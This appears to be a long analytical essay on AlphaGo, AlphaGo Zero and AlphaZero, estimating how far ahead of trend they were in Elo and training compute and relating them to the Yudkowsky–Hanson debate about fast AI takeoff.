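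The forecasts moved fast once play began. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) closed on 12 March at 98%, by which time AlphaGo had won at least the first two games. After those two games, users answering Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining* gave him a 25% chance, and he went on to win the fourth game. If one treats the games as independent, a 64% chance of AlphaGo winning the match means about a 57% chance in each game, or a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. A 25% chance of Lee winning at least one of the last three means AlphaGo had a 91% chance in each, or a lead of about 400 points. The implied lead had therefore grown by about 350 points after two games, more than a year of progress at the old rate.

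## AlphaGo Zero, the size of the jump and the computing power behind it

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185, more than 3,200 points above the strongest rival program DeepMind had tested two years earlier.

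From this result, Christiano estimated that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of schedule, and ten years is AI Impacts' threshold for a discontinuity. Small changes in the inputs move the estimate above or below that threshold. DeepMind also used an exceptional amount of computing power, so part of the lead may have come from spending rather than a better method.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero replaces the original's policy and value networks with a single network that has two outputs, and doesn't use the quick games. The network's input is the last eight board positions and the colour of the player to move. One output gives each move a probability, p. The other is a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates how likely that player is to win.

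Training started with a random network, which played random moves. Before each move in a game against itself, the program ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the network much as in the original AlphaGo. Because the search looked ahead, it usually found better moves than the network alone. DeepMind trained the network to match the results of the search.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B a probability of 10%, but the search runs 300 of its 1,600 simulations on A and 1,200 on B. The targets are then 19% for A and 75% for B, and training shifts the network's probabilities towards them. The next search starts from these improved probabilities, so it can find even better moves.

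Training adjusts the network to reduce the following quantity, averaged over many positions:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is 1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost, so (z − v)² measures the error in predicting the winner. If v is 0.6, this error is 0.16 after a win and 2.56 after a loss. The search gave each move a share π of its simulations, and −Σ π log p is smallest when the network's probabilities, p, match those shares. The final term keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large.

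The original AlphaGo's policy network also improved through self-play, but it learned only from who won, so every move in a game, good or bad, got the same feedback. AlphaGo Zero's search gave it a separate correction for each move. As a safeguard, DeepMind let a new network generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. Silver and colleagues report that strength rose smoothly throughout training.

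### Four versions in two years

The 2017 paper compares four versions of AlphaGo. TPUs are Google's own chips for running neural networks.

| Version | Date | How it learned | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | October 2015 | Human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| Lee | March 2016 | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| Master | January 2017 | Human games, then the new method | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
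| Zero | October 2017 | The new method only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The 100–0 match used a program from a three-day training run, while the 5,185 rating came from a separate 40-day run. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games and used a network of 20 blocks, each a small group of layers. Its program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although AlphaGo Lee had taken months to train. The 40-day run produced 29 million games and used a network of 40 blocks. Its program beat Master 89–11, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 rating points, close to the 327-point gap in their ratings.

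Master used the same network design and learning method as Zero, but it started from human games and kept some hand-written features. It was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, compared with 1,446 for Zero. Most of the gain from Lee to Zero therefore did not depend on leaving out human games.

### Christiano's two estimates

Christiano made two calculations on the same day of his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. He first worked in stones, estimating that AlphaGo Zero was about eight stones stronger than the original AlphaGo. That put it seven to ten stones ahead of the old trend of about one stone a year. He attributed three of those stones to computing power and called the result about six years ahead of schedule. He then lowered this to about five years because he thought DeepMind's way of measuring Elo exaggerated the margin.

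After Yudkowsky objected to stones, Christiano redid the calculation in Elo. He put the best system about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, and the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead

He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play, and some more because self-play inflates ratings, which left seven to nine years. His final best guess was about ten. He did not show how he got from there to ten, but he said he had understated how much of the gap came from reaching Lee Sedol's level.

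The change of unit matters mainly because it changed the yearly rate of progress. At one stone (230 points) a year, 3,200 points would be 14 years of progress rather than 16, and the lead would be nine years rather than 11.

Christiano's starting date needs a bigger correction, as it did in his estimate for the first AlphaGo. The figure of 3,200 matches the gap between AlphaGo Zero and the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, which is rated about 1,900 in the chart DeepMind (2017) released with the results. DeepMind tested that version only two years before it published AlphaGo Zero, so Christiano subtracted three years too many. With his other figures unchanged, and before any deductions, the lead is 14 years.

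Christiano's deduction for hardware is harder to check. Two years of progress is 400 points, or four doublings of computing power at Grace's estimate of 100 points per doubling. However, AlphaGo Zero did not need much hardware to play well. When DeepMind switched off the search and had the network choose its most probable move, its rating was 3,055, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan with its 176 GPUs and more than 1,100 above Crazy Stone. Choosing a move this way takes a single pass through the network, so hardware during play explains little of that lead over Crazy Stone. Most of the computing had moved from play to training, which Christiano's deduction did not cover.

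### How far to trust the ratings

DeepMind calculated the ratings mostly from games between programs, and most of the strong ones were versions of AlphaGo. A new version may be very good at beating related programs that play similarly, without being equally superior to other opponents. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, notes that Elo assumes strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors and might fail slightly in Go.

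Silver and colleagues included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating the ratings, which would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". But those matches link only AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee to human ratings. The 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero comes from games between programs.

The best check on that range from games against humans is Master's 60–0 record in online games against top professionals in January 2017. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* gives the best human, Ke Jie, a rating of about 3,700. If that rating is on DeepMind's scale, Master was almost 1,200 points stronger and should have lost about one game in 800. But a program with a lead of roughly 500 points, which would lose about one game in 20, would have about a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row. The record is therefore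 good evidence for a lead of roughly 500 points, but it doesn't show whether the lead was 500 or 1,200.

Handicap games point to a smaller gap. If a stone is worth 230 Elo points, the gap between Lee and Zero would be more than six stones, but Shin Jinseo needed only two to beat KataGo in their 2026 match. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, reported that two stones were worth about 17 points of territory. Shin had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. KataGo is a different program, and a stone may be worth far more than 230 Elo points at this level, so the match doesn't show how much Zero's rating is inflated.

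### Either side of ten years

The next table repeats Christiano's calculation with different inputs. The reduced gap of 2,533 points assumes, for illustration, that half of the distance between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero is inflation. The rate of 150 points a year applies if a rank is worth 150 points, as DeepMind's ratings of the older programs suggest. The rate of 115 is half a stone a year, roughly the pace after 2012.

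| Gap in Elo | Progress per year | Years elapsed | Deduction for hardware | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 200 | 5 | None | 11 |
| 3,200 | 200 | 5 | 2 years | 9 |
| 3,200 | 230 | 5 | None | 9 |
| 3,200 | 150 | 5 | None | 16 |
| 3,256 | 200 | 2 | None | 14 |
| 2,533 | 200 | 2 | None | 11 |
| 2,533 | 200 | 2 | 2 years | 9 |
| 3,256 | 115 | 2 | None | 26 |

Christiano's ten years is a reasonable guess, though probably a little low given the error in the starting date. Whether AlphaGo Zero falls just above or just below the threshold for a discontinuity depends on the value of a rank and the size of the allowance for inflation. No one has measured either well, and several defensible choices lead to each result.

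All these figures treat two years of work at DeepMind as one jump. AI Impacts instead compares each new record with the one before it, which divides the gain into four steps. At 200 points a year:

| Step | Gain in Elo | Years since the last record | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone to Fan | 1,215 | Almost none | 6 |
| Fan to Lee | 595 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Lee to Master | 1,119 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
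| Master to Zero | 327 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Together, the steps put AlphaGo about 14 years ahead of the old trend, but no single step reaches ten years. AlphaGo Zero, the version most often cited as a shock, is the smallest step, at roughly one year. AI Impacts normally accepted a new trend after two surprising results in a row, and doing so here shrinks the later steps further. A line through AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee rises by about 1,400 points a year. AlphaGo Master falls almost exactly on that line, and AlphaGo Zero falls well below it.

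For the takeoff debate, the total gain matters more than the individual steps, because one project can get far ahead of everyone else through several moderate advances in quick succession. The steps matter for judging how much warning each version gave of the next, which was five to ten months, and only for people who knew how strong the latest version was.

### How much computing the training took

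AlphaGo Zero played its matches on one machine with four TPUs, but training it took far more computing power. Each self-play move took about 0.4 seconds. If games averaged 200 moves, the 29 million games of the 40-day run would add up to more than 70 years of play on one such machine. To finish in 40 days, DeepMind would have needed nearly 700 machines playing at the same time.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems. Since about 2010, the compute used to train ordinary systems had doubled roughly every six months. Near the end of 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began releasing systems trained with 10 to 100 times more compute than that trend implied. Sevilla and colleagues separated large-scale systems from ordinary ones partly by eye, and were not confident in the division.

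Master and Zero stood out even among the large systems. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to the systems that set new records for training compute between 2016 and 2022. The trend line accounted for 66% of the variation with Master and Zero included and 93% without them. In their table, the doubling time falls from 8.5 months to 7.5 when the two programs are left out, though their text gives the first figure as about a year. The first fit uses only seven systems and the second only nine, because some later systems count as records only if Master and Zero are ignored.

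According to an earlier analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much training compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. With a doubling time of 7.5 months, the expected increase was about 18-fold. If GPT-3 was on trend, AlphaGo Zero used about 12 times as much compute as the trend predicted for its date, a level the trend would have reached a little over two years later.

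The difference in cost is larger. Sevilla and colleagues quote rough outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, which came later and had commercial uses. They wonder whether publicity justified the expense and whether AlphaGo was a unique project, but they have no inside knowledge to settle either question.

These comparisons use the trend for AI as a whole. For game-playing systems alone, Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend, partly because the data mixed a few huge corporate projects with many modest ones. Brundage had the same difficulty when he tried to adjust for the size of AlphaGo's team.

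### What more computing buys

Researchers have since measured how playing strength rises with training compute for programs of this type. They used the method of AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, on games small enough to train many programs with little compute.

Jones chose Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. The game works on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty. Jones trained about 200 networks of different widths and depths, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. The snapshots played one another, and the best also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

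For each board size, Jones plotted the highest Elo rating that any program reached with a given amount of compute. Each curve is flat at first, while programs play at random, then rises in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times as much compute adds about 500 points, so a program with twice its opponent's compute scores about 70%.

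Jones rounds this to two thirds and compares it to a simple contest, a resemblance Christiano had pointed out. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. Perhaps more compute mainly lets a program try more strategies, but Jones presents the resemblance only as a suggestive coincidence.

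Jones also found no "spikes" in strength, where a program reaches some key insight and suddenly improves, either as compute increased or as the board grew. Whether spikes would appear had been an open question. Results on small boards predicted results on larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones included more board sizes. Someone with a new method could therefore use small experiments to forecast roughly what a large one would achieve, at least in Hex.

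Jones also found that a program trained with ten times more computing could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computing during play. AlphaGo Zero fits this pattern, since even without search its network nearly matched AlphaGo Fan.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained every configuration six times from different random starting points and rated more than 2,000 programs in all. They express strength as a quantity γ, defined so that a player's expected score is its own γ divided by the sum of both players' γ. Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of γ. They found:

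γ ∝ C^0.55 for training compute C, with the best network size for each budget

γ ∝ N^0.88 for network size N, with ample compute (0.87 in Pentago)

An exponent of 0.55 means that ten times as much compute multiplies γ by about 3.5 and adds 220 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute has an expected score of 59%. The corresponding exponent for Hex is about 1.3, and Neumann and Gros could not say why it is so much higher. They suggest that the games themselves may differ, or that the gap may arise because Jones varied the depth of the networks while they varied only the width. They also warn that the exact exponents could change with better-tuned training, and regard the regular pattern as the main finding. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, a follow-up from 2024, extends the pattern at least partly to Oware and checkers, reporting power laws for both.

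Inflated ratings do not seem to produce these curves. Jones recalculated the Hex ratings from games against a single top program and got noisier curves of similar shape. Neumann and Gros rated their Connect Four programs against players built from a perfect solver with varying amounts of error, and the exponent for network size hardly changed. Both checks used games with a known perfect strategy, so doubt remains about AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185.

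### How much of the jump was bought

If Go behaved like these smaller games, AlphaGo Zero's extra training compute would explain only a small part of its lead. It used about 12 times more compute than the general trend, which would add 240 to 540 points, or one to three years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting that from Christiano's ten years leaves seven to nine.

At the Hex rate, the 2,041-point gain from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero would take about 12,000 times more compute. Irpan estimates that AlphaGo Fan trained for about a month on 50 GPUs, or about four GPU-years. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used about 300 TPU-years, so to reach that multiple, each TPU would have had to do the work of about 170 of those GPUs, far more than the real difference between the chips. The increase in compute is therefore too small to explain the gain at the Hex rate, and at the Connect Four rate it is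 too small by a factor of many thousands.

But that conclusion depends on the ratings. If half of the points above AlphaGo Lee are inflation, the gain is about 1,300 points, which at the Hex rate would take only about 430 times more compute. Each TPU would have had to match about six GPUs, which is quite possible. So one can still argue that more compute explains nearly the whole improvement, but only by assuming both heavy rating inflation and the steeper of the two measured rates.

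DeepMind's experiment is more direct evidence that the method mattered. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games and gave each resulting program five seconds a move. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's network design with a residual one, in which shortcuts between layers make very deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. Together, the two gains nearly equal the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

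The games in this experiment came from a finished AlphaGo Zero run, so the old design learned from data that it could not have generated on its own. The result shows that the new design made much better use of the same data, but not how strong the old one would have become with the same computing power. The contributions of design and computing power don't simply add up, because a better network makes each unit of self-play more useful.

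DeepMind may also have wasted part of the compute. Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.62. By that rule, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to a hundred times too small for the compute DeepMind used. They note as evidence that strength barely rose during the long final stretches of both training runs. The rule may not apply to DeepMind's systems, because Go is a much larger game than Connect Four or Pentago, which Neumann and Gros studied, and DeepMind used a different type of network. A small network also runs faster, which helps when time per move is short.

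A scaling curve shows how the performance of an existing method changes with more computing power. It can explain why AlphaGo Zero improved steadily during training, and why a longer run with a larger network produced a stronger program. But a new method can shift the whole curve upward or make it steeper. The old method's curve does not show when somebody will think of using search results as training targets, or how much stronger that idea will make a program for a given amount of computing power.

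### Doing the same for less

Later projects show how much a change of method can reduce the computing power needed to reach a given strength. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a replication of AlphaZero, took about 74 GPU-years to train. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which surpassed ELF's final strength with 1.4 GPU-years, about 50 times less. Its main run used fewer than 30 GPUs for 19 days. At the rates measured in Hex and Connect Four, a 50-fold gain in efficiency is equivalent to between 370 and 850 Elo points, or two to four years of progress at the old rate.

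KataGo needed less computing because of several changes. Training a network to predict the winner requires many finished games, while training it to choose moves requires deep searches. Wu therefore had KataGo search deeply on only a quarter of its moves and play the rest quickly, which produced more games with the same computing. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. Checking these predictions against the finished game gives much more specific feedback than the result alone, for example by showing that KataGo lost a corner it was predicted to own. KataGo also started with a small network and moved to larger ones during training.

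Some of these improvements apply to many problems, while others depend on features of Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model for training with limited computing power, but says the best balance between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between Go and chess.

Costs have continued to fall. Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher, spent a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo. In a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, he says that work which once took a research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing, which he credits partly to language models that write code. That is up to ten thousand times less than the $35 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero, in under nine years, although the two figures may not be for programs of equal strength.

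KataGo's savings suggest that DeepMind's spending sped up progress by only two or three years, since a small team could have used KataGo's techniques to reach similar strength by about 2020. But Wu was improving a method that DeepMind had already published, so we can't infer from those savings how long the field would have taken to find that method on its own.

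## What Yudkowsky and Hanson drew from AlphaGo Zero

Within days of AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017, Yudkowsky argued that the program supported his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson, who replied that it was hardly evidence for either side. Neither disputed that the program was impressive, but they disagreed about what had made it so strong and whether the same thing could happen in AI with a much wider range of abilities.

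### Architecture, content and the lone project

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the 2008 blog posts and a live follow-up debate from 2011. Yudkowsky thought that a mind's power comes mostly from its architecture, meaning a few general methods of learning and reasoning. Hanson thought it comes mostly from content, meaning a vast stock of particular knowledge, skills and specialised parts. He compared a mind to New York, arguing that few people would move to a better-planned city in the desert because thousands of details make a city valuable. In 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more major insights to understand intelligence well enough to build it.

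They also disagreed about Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Hanson found it plausible that, as the project assumed, AI systems learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. Yudkowsky called Cyc's knowledge fake. He proposed replacing the English names in such a system with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought the test would show that Cyc had no knowledge of the real world.

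This dispute affects whether one project could pull far ahead of the others. If a few insights are enough, a small team might find them and build an AI that improves itself until it outmatches everyone else. But if progress takes thousands of small innovations, every team depends on the others. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and planned to use each new tool to build better ones. The team never came close to dominance, and it lost most of its funding a few years after the demonstration.

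In 2017 Yudkowsky and Hanson had much the same argument about Go that they had had about technology in general in 2011. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that the history of technology was full of teams that got far ahead. Hanson answered that those teams got ahead on something narrow, while Yudkowsky was imagining a lead in mental ability as a whole.

### Yudkowsky's three arguments

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) first points out that AlphaGo Zero played better after DeepMind discarded what people had learned about Go. People had developed opening sequences and tactics over centuries, and experts taught them to children from an early age. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge like this was the main barrier to rapid gains by AI in many domains at once.

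Yudkowsky's second argument concerns DeepMind's lead. On Hanson's view, one laboratory is unlikely to get far ahead, because adapting AI to any task requires components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero had a simple design and needed few of them. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build it, the reason was Google's special chips, DeepMind's skill at using existing ideas, or both.

The third argument is about speed. In two years, the best Go programs went from not coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky's original case for foom relied mostly on AI improving itself. In Go, people had made the improvements, by simplifying the architecture, so he concluded that progress could look like foom even without self-improvement.

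Yudkowsky expected people to object that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He answered that humans had the same rules and still took centuries to learn the game. Hanson's side could retreat to the claim that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast AI would be slow to learn from experience or from people. Yudkowsky wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because he thought the world would end if it was false. He agreed that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. But he would not expect a narrow system to progress this quickly if even general AI had to progress slowly, with help from a whole economy.

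Yudkowsky also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He explained that reality was further from Hanson's position than his own was. This defence is coherent. If Yudkowsky's view gave such progress a 10% chance and Hanson's gave it 2%, the result would favour Yudkowsky's view five to one, even though both men expected it not to happen. But neither man had stated such probabilities beforehand, so any estimate of the size of the advantage is made in hindsight.

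### Hanson's reply

Hanson had already agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He wrote that AI had often progressed fast in narrow domains but slowly when averaged over all domains. He had estimated that, at past rates, human-level AI might take centuries.

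Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple, general tool that outperforms people at particular tasks. Computers already sort lists faster than any person, and linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, makes better predictions than people do. He welcomed the new tool and expected more to follow. But the existing tools had not brought AI anywhere near the breadth of human ability, and he doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last one needed, or even close to the last.

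Hanson conceded that architecture can matter a lot within one simple tool. Most software, however, solves problems by combining many tools in complicated ways, and programmers struggle mainly with that complexity. He argued that the details matter much more than the architecture in such systems, and said this was what he had meant when he played down architecture in the earlier debate.

Hanson rejected the view that, with enough simple tools, perhaps a few obvious combinations could do almost every job in the economy, and the first team to find the last missing tool might foom. He granted that neither side could easily prove the other wrong. The best evidence, he wrote, would be the actual complexity of strong, broad systems, arguably including the human brain. Until human-level AI exists, researchers could study the broadest AI systems available. A single capable system that uses mainly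 one tool can't be much evidence either way.

Some readers objected that AlphaGo Zero must be at least some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Hanson replied by comparing this to terrorism, where a big attack is technically evidence that attacks are becoming worse, but each quiet day before it was evidence that they were becoming milder, and the two may cancel out. This reasoning works if tools as powerful as AlphaGo Zero appear about as often as expected. Hanson gave no expected rate, so his readers could not tell whether AlphaGo Zero had come early.

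AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists evidence that could change his view of intelligence, including "lumpy" innovations that greatly improve a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero is arguably an example. In DeepMind's test, two changes to the network's design added about 1,200 rating points. If Hanson's reply succeeds, it does so because a lumpy innovation in a narrow system doesn't necessarily mean that broad systems will improve in the same way.

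### What Go provides for free

AlphaGo Zero could do without human knowledge partly because of the kind of game Go is. Its rules are exact, so the search could work out the position after any move it considered. Self-play produced as many games as the computers had time for, and every game ended with a clear winner. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz added that both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and a program can list every legal move. Another commenter pointed out that a person who has never been to China can learn about it only from other people. But in Go, the rules and the board contain everything a player needs.

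Three days is also a misleading measure of how much practice the program had, because its 4.9 million games would take about 12 years of nonstop play on one machine.

Another commenter tried to compare this with human experience. If 120 million people had each played 44,000 games in a lifetime, humanity would have needed about five trillion games to reach its level of skill, a million times as many as AlphaGo Zero played. But one person's 44,000 games are less than 1% of AlphaGo Zero's total. Other readers replied that people improve mainly by analysing positions, so counting games is not very informative. Still, the two comparisons suggest that human knowledge lets a person become strong after relatively few games, and that a program that can play millions needs it much less.

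Discarding human games did not account for most of AlphaGo Zero's improvement, since AlphaGo Master started by training on them and was nearly as strong. The experiment shows that a program can reach this level without human games, but not that training on them had limited earlier programs.

Knowledge of Go was also still useful after 2017. Wu trained versions of KataGo with one component removed at a time. Some of KataGo's inputs are specific to Go, such as whether a player can capture stones in a "ladder", a common forced sequence. Without these inputs and its rules for ending games, KataGo took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. Without predictions of the score and of who would own each point, it took about 1.65 times as long. If the two effects multiply, knowledge of the game cut training time by more than half. This is a useful saving, but it is far smaller than the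 barrier that Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson would imply.

### How long DeepMind stayed ahead

Other developers began copying AlphaGo Zero almost at once. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released the code for Leela Zero six days after DeepMind's paper appeared. He had no data centre, so volunteers ran self-play games on their own computers and sent in the results.

Two large companies, Tencent and Facebook, moved faster. The survey *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the Chinese company Tencent's PhoenixGo as a strong program with AlphaGo Zero's architecture. PhoenixGo won an international computer Go tournament in April 2018, in which Leela Zero came third. Facebook released ELF OpenGo a few days later. *ELF OpenGo*, by Ma, Pinkerton and colleagues, calls it the first open-source program to convincingly demonstrate superhuman play. It won all 20 of its games against professionals,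 and according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its four opponents were all in the world's top 30.

| Program | Developer | Milestone | Time after DeepMind's paper | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Pascutto and volunteers | Code released, 25 October 2017 | 6 days | Volunteers' computers, over several years |
| PhoenixGo | Tencent | Tournament win, 28 April 2018 | 6 months | – |
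| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | Released, 2 May 2018 | 6½ months | About 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | David Wu | First release, 27 February 2019 | 16 months | 1.4 GPU-years to surpass ELF OpenGo |

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so nobody knows exactly when these programs matched it. But they reached superhuman strength within about half a year after DeepMind published its method. DeepMind's lead was about 16 months if measured from January 2017, when AlphaGo Master beat top professionals online.

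These dates count against Yudkowsky's explanation of the lead. Facebook trained its program on about 2,000 GPUs, without Google's chips, and DeepMind's expertise did not stay exclusive for long after it published the paper. DeepMind's main advantages were the idea and the willingness to pay for a large test of it.

DeepMind published its method voluntarily, so the copies show only how fast others can follow instructions, not what would happen if a laboratory kept its method secret. In 2011 Hanson said that secrets leak in every industry, and Yudkowsky answered that organisations can keep them if they spend enough.

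Whether 16 months is a long lead depends on the pace of progress. Hanson pointed out in the same debate that a year is a long time if the world economy doubles every month. In the ten months between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, DeepMind made more than five years of progress at the old rate. If AI were improving that fast at everything, even a six-month lead could be decisive.

The copies also bear on an older disagreement about whether AI projects could share what their systems had learned. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a comparison of the two men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's view that differences in design would make this very hard, so each project's gains would stay within that project. Hanson expected designs to converge as the field matured, which would make sharing easier. Hanson was right about Go, where Wu notes that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo could run each other's networks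 and that Leela Zero trained partly on ELF's games. The two were compatible because both had copied the same published design.

KataGo's later gains also look more like the progress Hanson described. Wu tested six improvements, each of which sped up training by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65, for a combined factor of about nine. One of them came from Facebook's Darkforest. So DeepMind made a few large improvements, and then a wider community found many smaller ones.

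### Fast progress without self-improvement

Yudkowsky's third argument makes the two years look more dramatic than they were. Crazy Stone's handicap wins show that programs were already closer to professional strength than he implied, and the later gain took far more training compute than expected from the general trend. Hanson had said in 2011 that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, but that explains only part of this gain.

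Yudkowsky was right that AlphaGo Zero did not redesign itself, but its training did contain a feedback loop between the network and the search. In 2008 he had used "recursion" to mean something stronger, an AI rewriting its own methods of thinking, which he predicted would almost certainly either fizzle out or explode. AlphaGo Zero's loop did not change its learning method or network design, and its strength barely rose towards the end of the longer training run. Progress within a fixed design can therefore be very fast and still level off. The main dispute about foom is still over what happens when an AI can also change its design, and Go offers no example of that.

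### The same arguments about GPT-2 and GPT-3

Around 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's essay and commented that much of it also applied to OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both used the transformer, a standard and fairly simple neural network design. With a lot of compute, this design beat many specialised programs without being retrained for their tasks, and a year later it improved substantially just by being made bigger. Kokotajlo was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead, because the best specialised systems still beat GPT-3 on many tasks. About a year later he judged that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of everyone else.

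Yudkowsky drew a similar conclusion. He said that Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3 to exist, and that simple designs had turned out to generalise even better than Yudkowsky himself had argued. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which quotes this discussion, looked for the argument in the book of the debate and did not find it. In the book, Yudkowsky predicts that human-level AI will be able to learn many different jobs, but he does not clearly predict that its architecture will be simple.

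Language models also provide the evidence that Hanson had asked for in 2017, since they are much broader than a Go program. Judged by architecture alone, they support Yudkowsky's view, because one simple design learns to translate, write programs and answer questions. But a trained model also contains billions of numbers that encode what it learned from human writing, and it is enormously complex if those are counted. One reader of Hanson's reply had already suggested that training data should count towards a system's complexity, with self-play adding the least. By that standard AlphaGo Zero is simple and GPT-3 is not, so AlphaGo Zero is the better example for Yudkowsky even though it is much narrower.

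Language models' dependence on human text is the strongest point in Hanson's favour. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* observes that developers trained GPT-4 on a large share of everything people have written, and that Google's report on its PaLM 2 model lists more contributors for data than for architecture. It adds that DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which is more like the real world than Go is, needed human games to start learning. Developers have since trained language models further on problems with checkable answers, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned, but the models still learn from human text first.

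Hanson did not predict how AI would acquire this content, though. He had praised Cyc's hand-written database, while language models learn from ordinary text with a general method. That is closer to the AI Yudkowsky described in 2011, which would rapidly take in human knowledge from the internet. In his scenario, however, a small team with a few key insights would build the AI before it read the internet on its own. Language models do this reading during training, which takes enormous amounts of compute. Yudkowsky had expected hardware to matter much less. In 2008 he estimated that a desktop computer of the time could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's.

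## AlphaZero in chess, and one method for several games

In December 2017, less than two months after publishing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a version that could also learn other games. It taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and beat one of the strongest programs in each.

Chess gives the best test of whether AlphaZero was a discontinuity, because the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated chess programs from 1984 to 2023. By that record, AlphaZero was between zero and five years ahead of the trend. Many people thought the real jump was that one method worked for three games, but this is harder to test because nobody had kept a similar record of generality.

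### One method, three networks

AlphaZero learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, by playing against itself and training a network to match the results of its own search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the parts that relied on features of Go were removed. The new network predicts the expected result rather than the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws. Training no longer treats rotated positions as equivalent, as it could in Go, because chess pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero also plays its training games with the latest network, without first testing it against the previous best. DeepMind kept nearly all the other settings the same for chess, shogi and Go.

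DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, each starting from random play, so no single trained program plays all three. People still had to encode each game's rules, pieces and moves.

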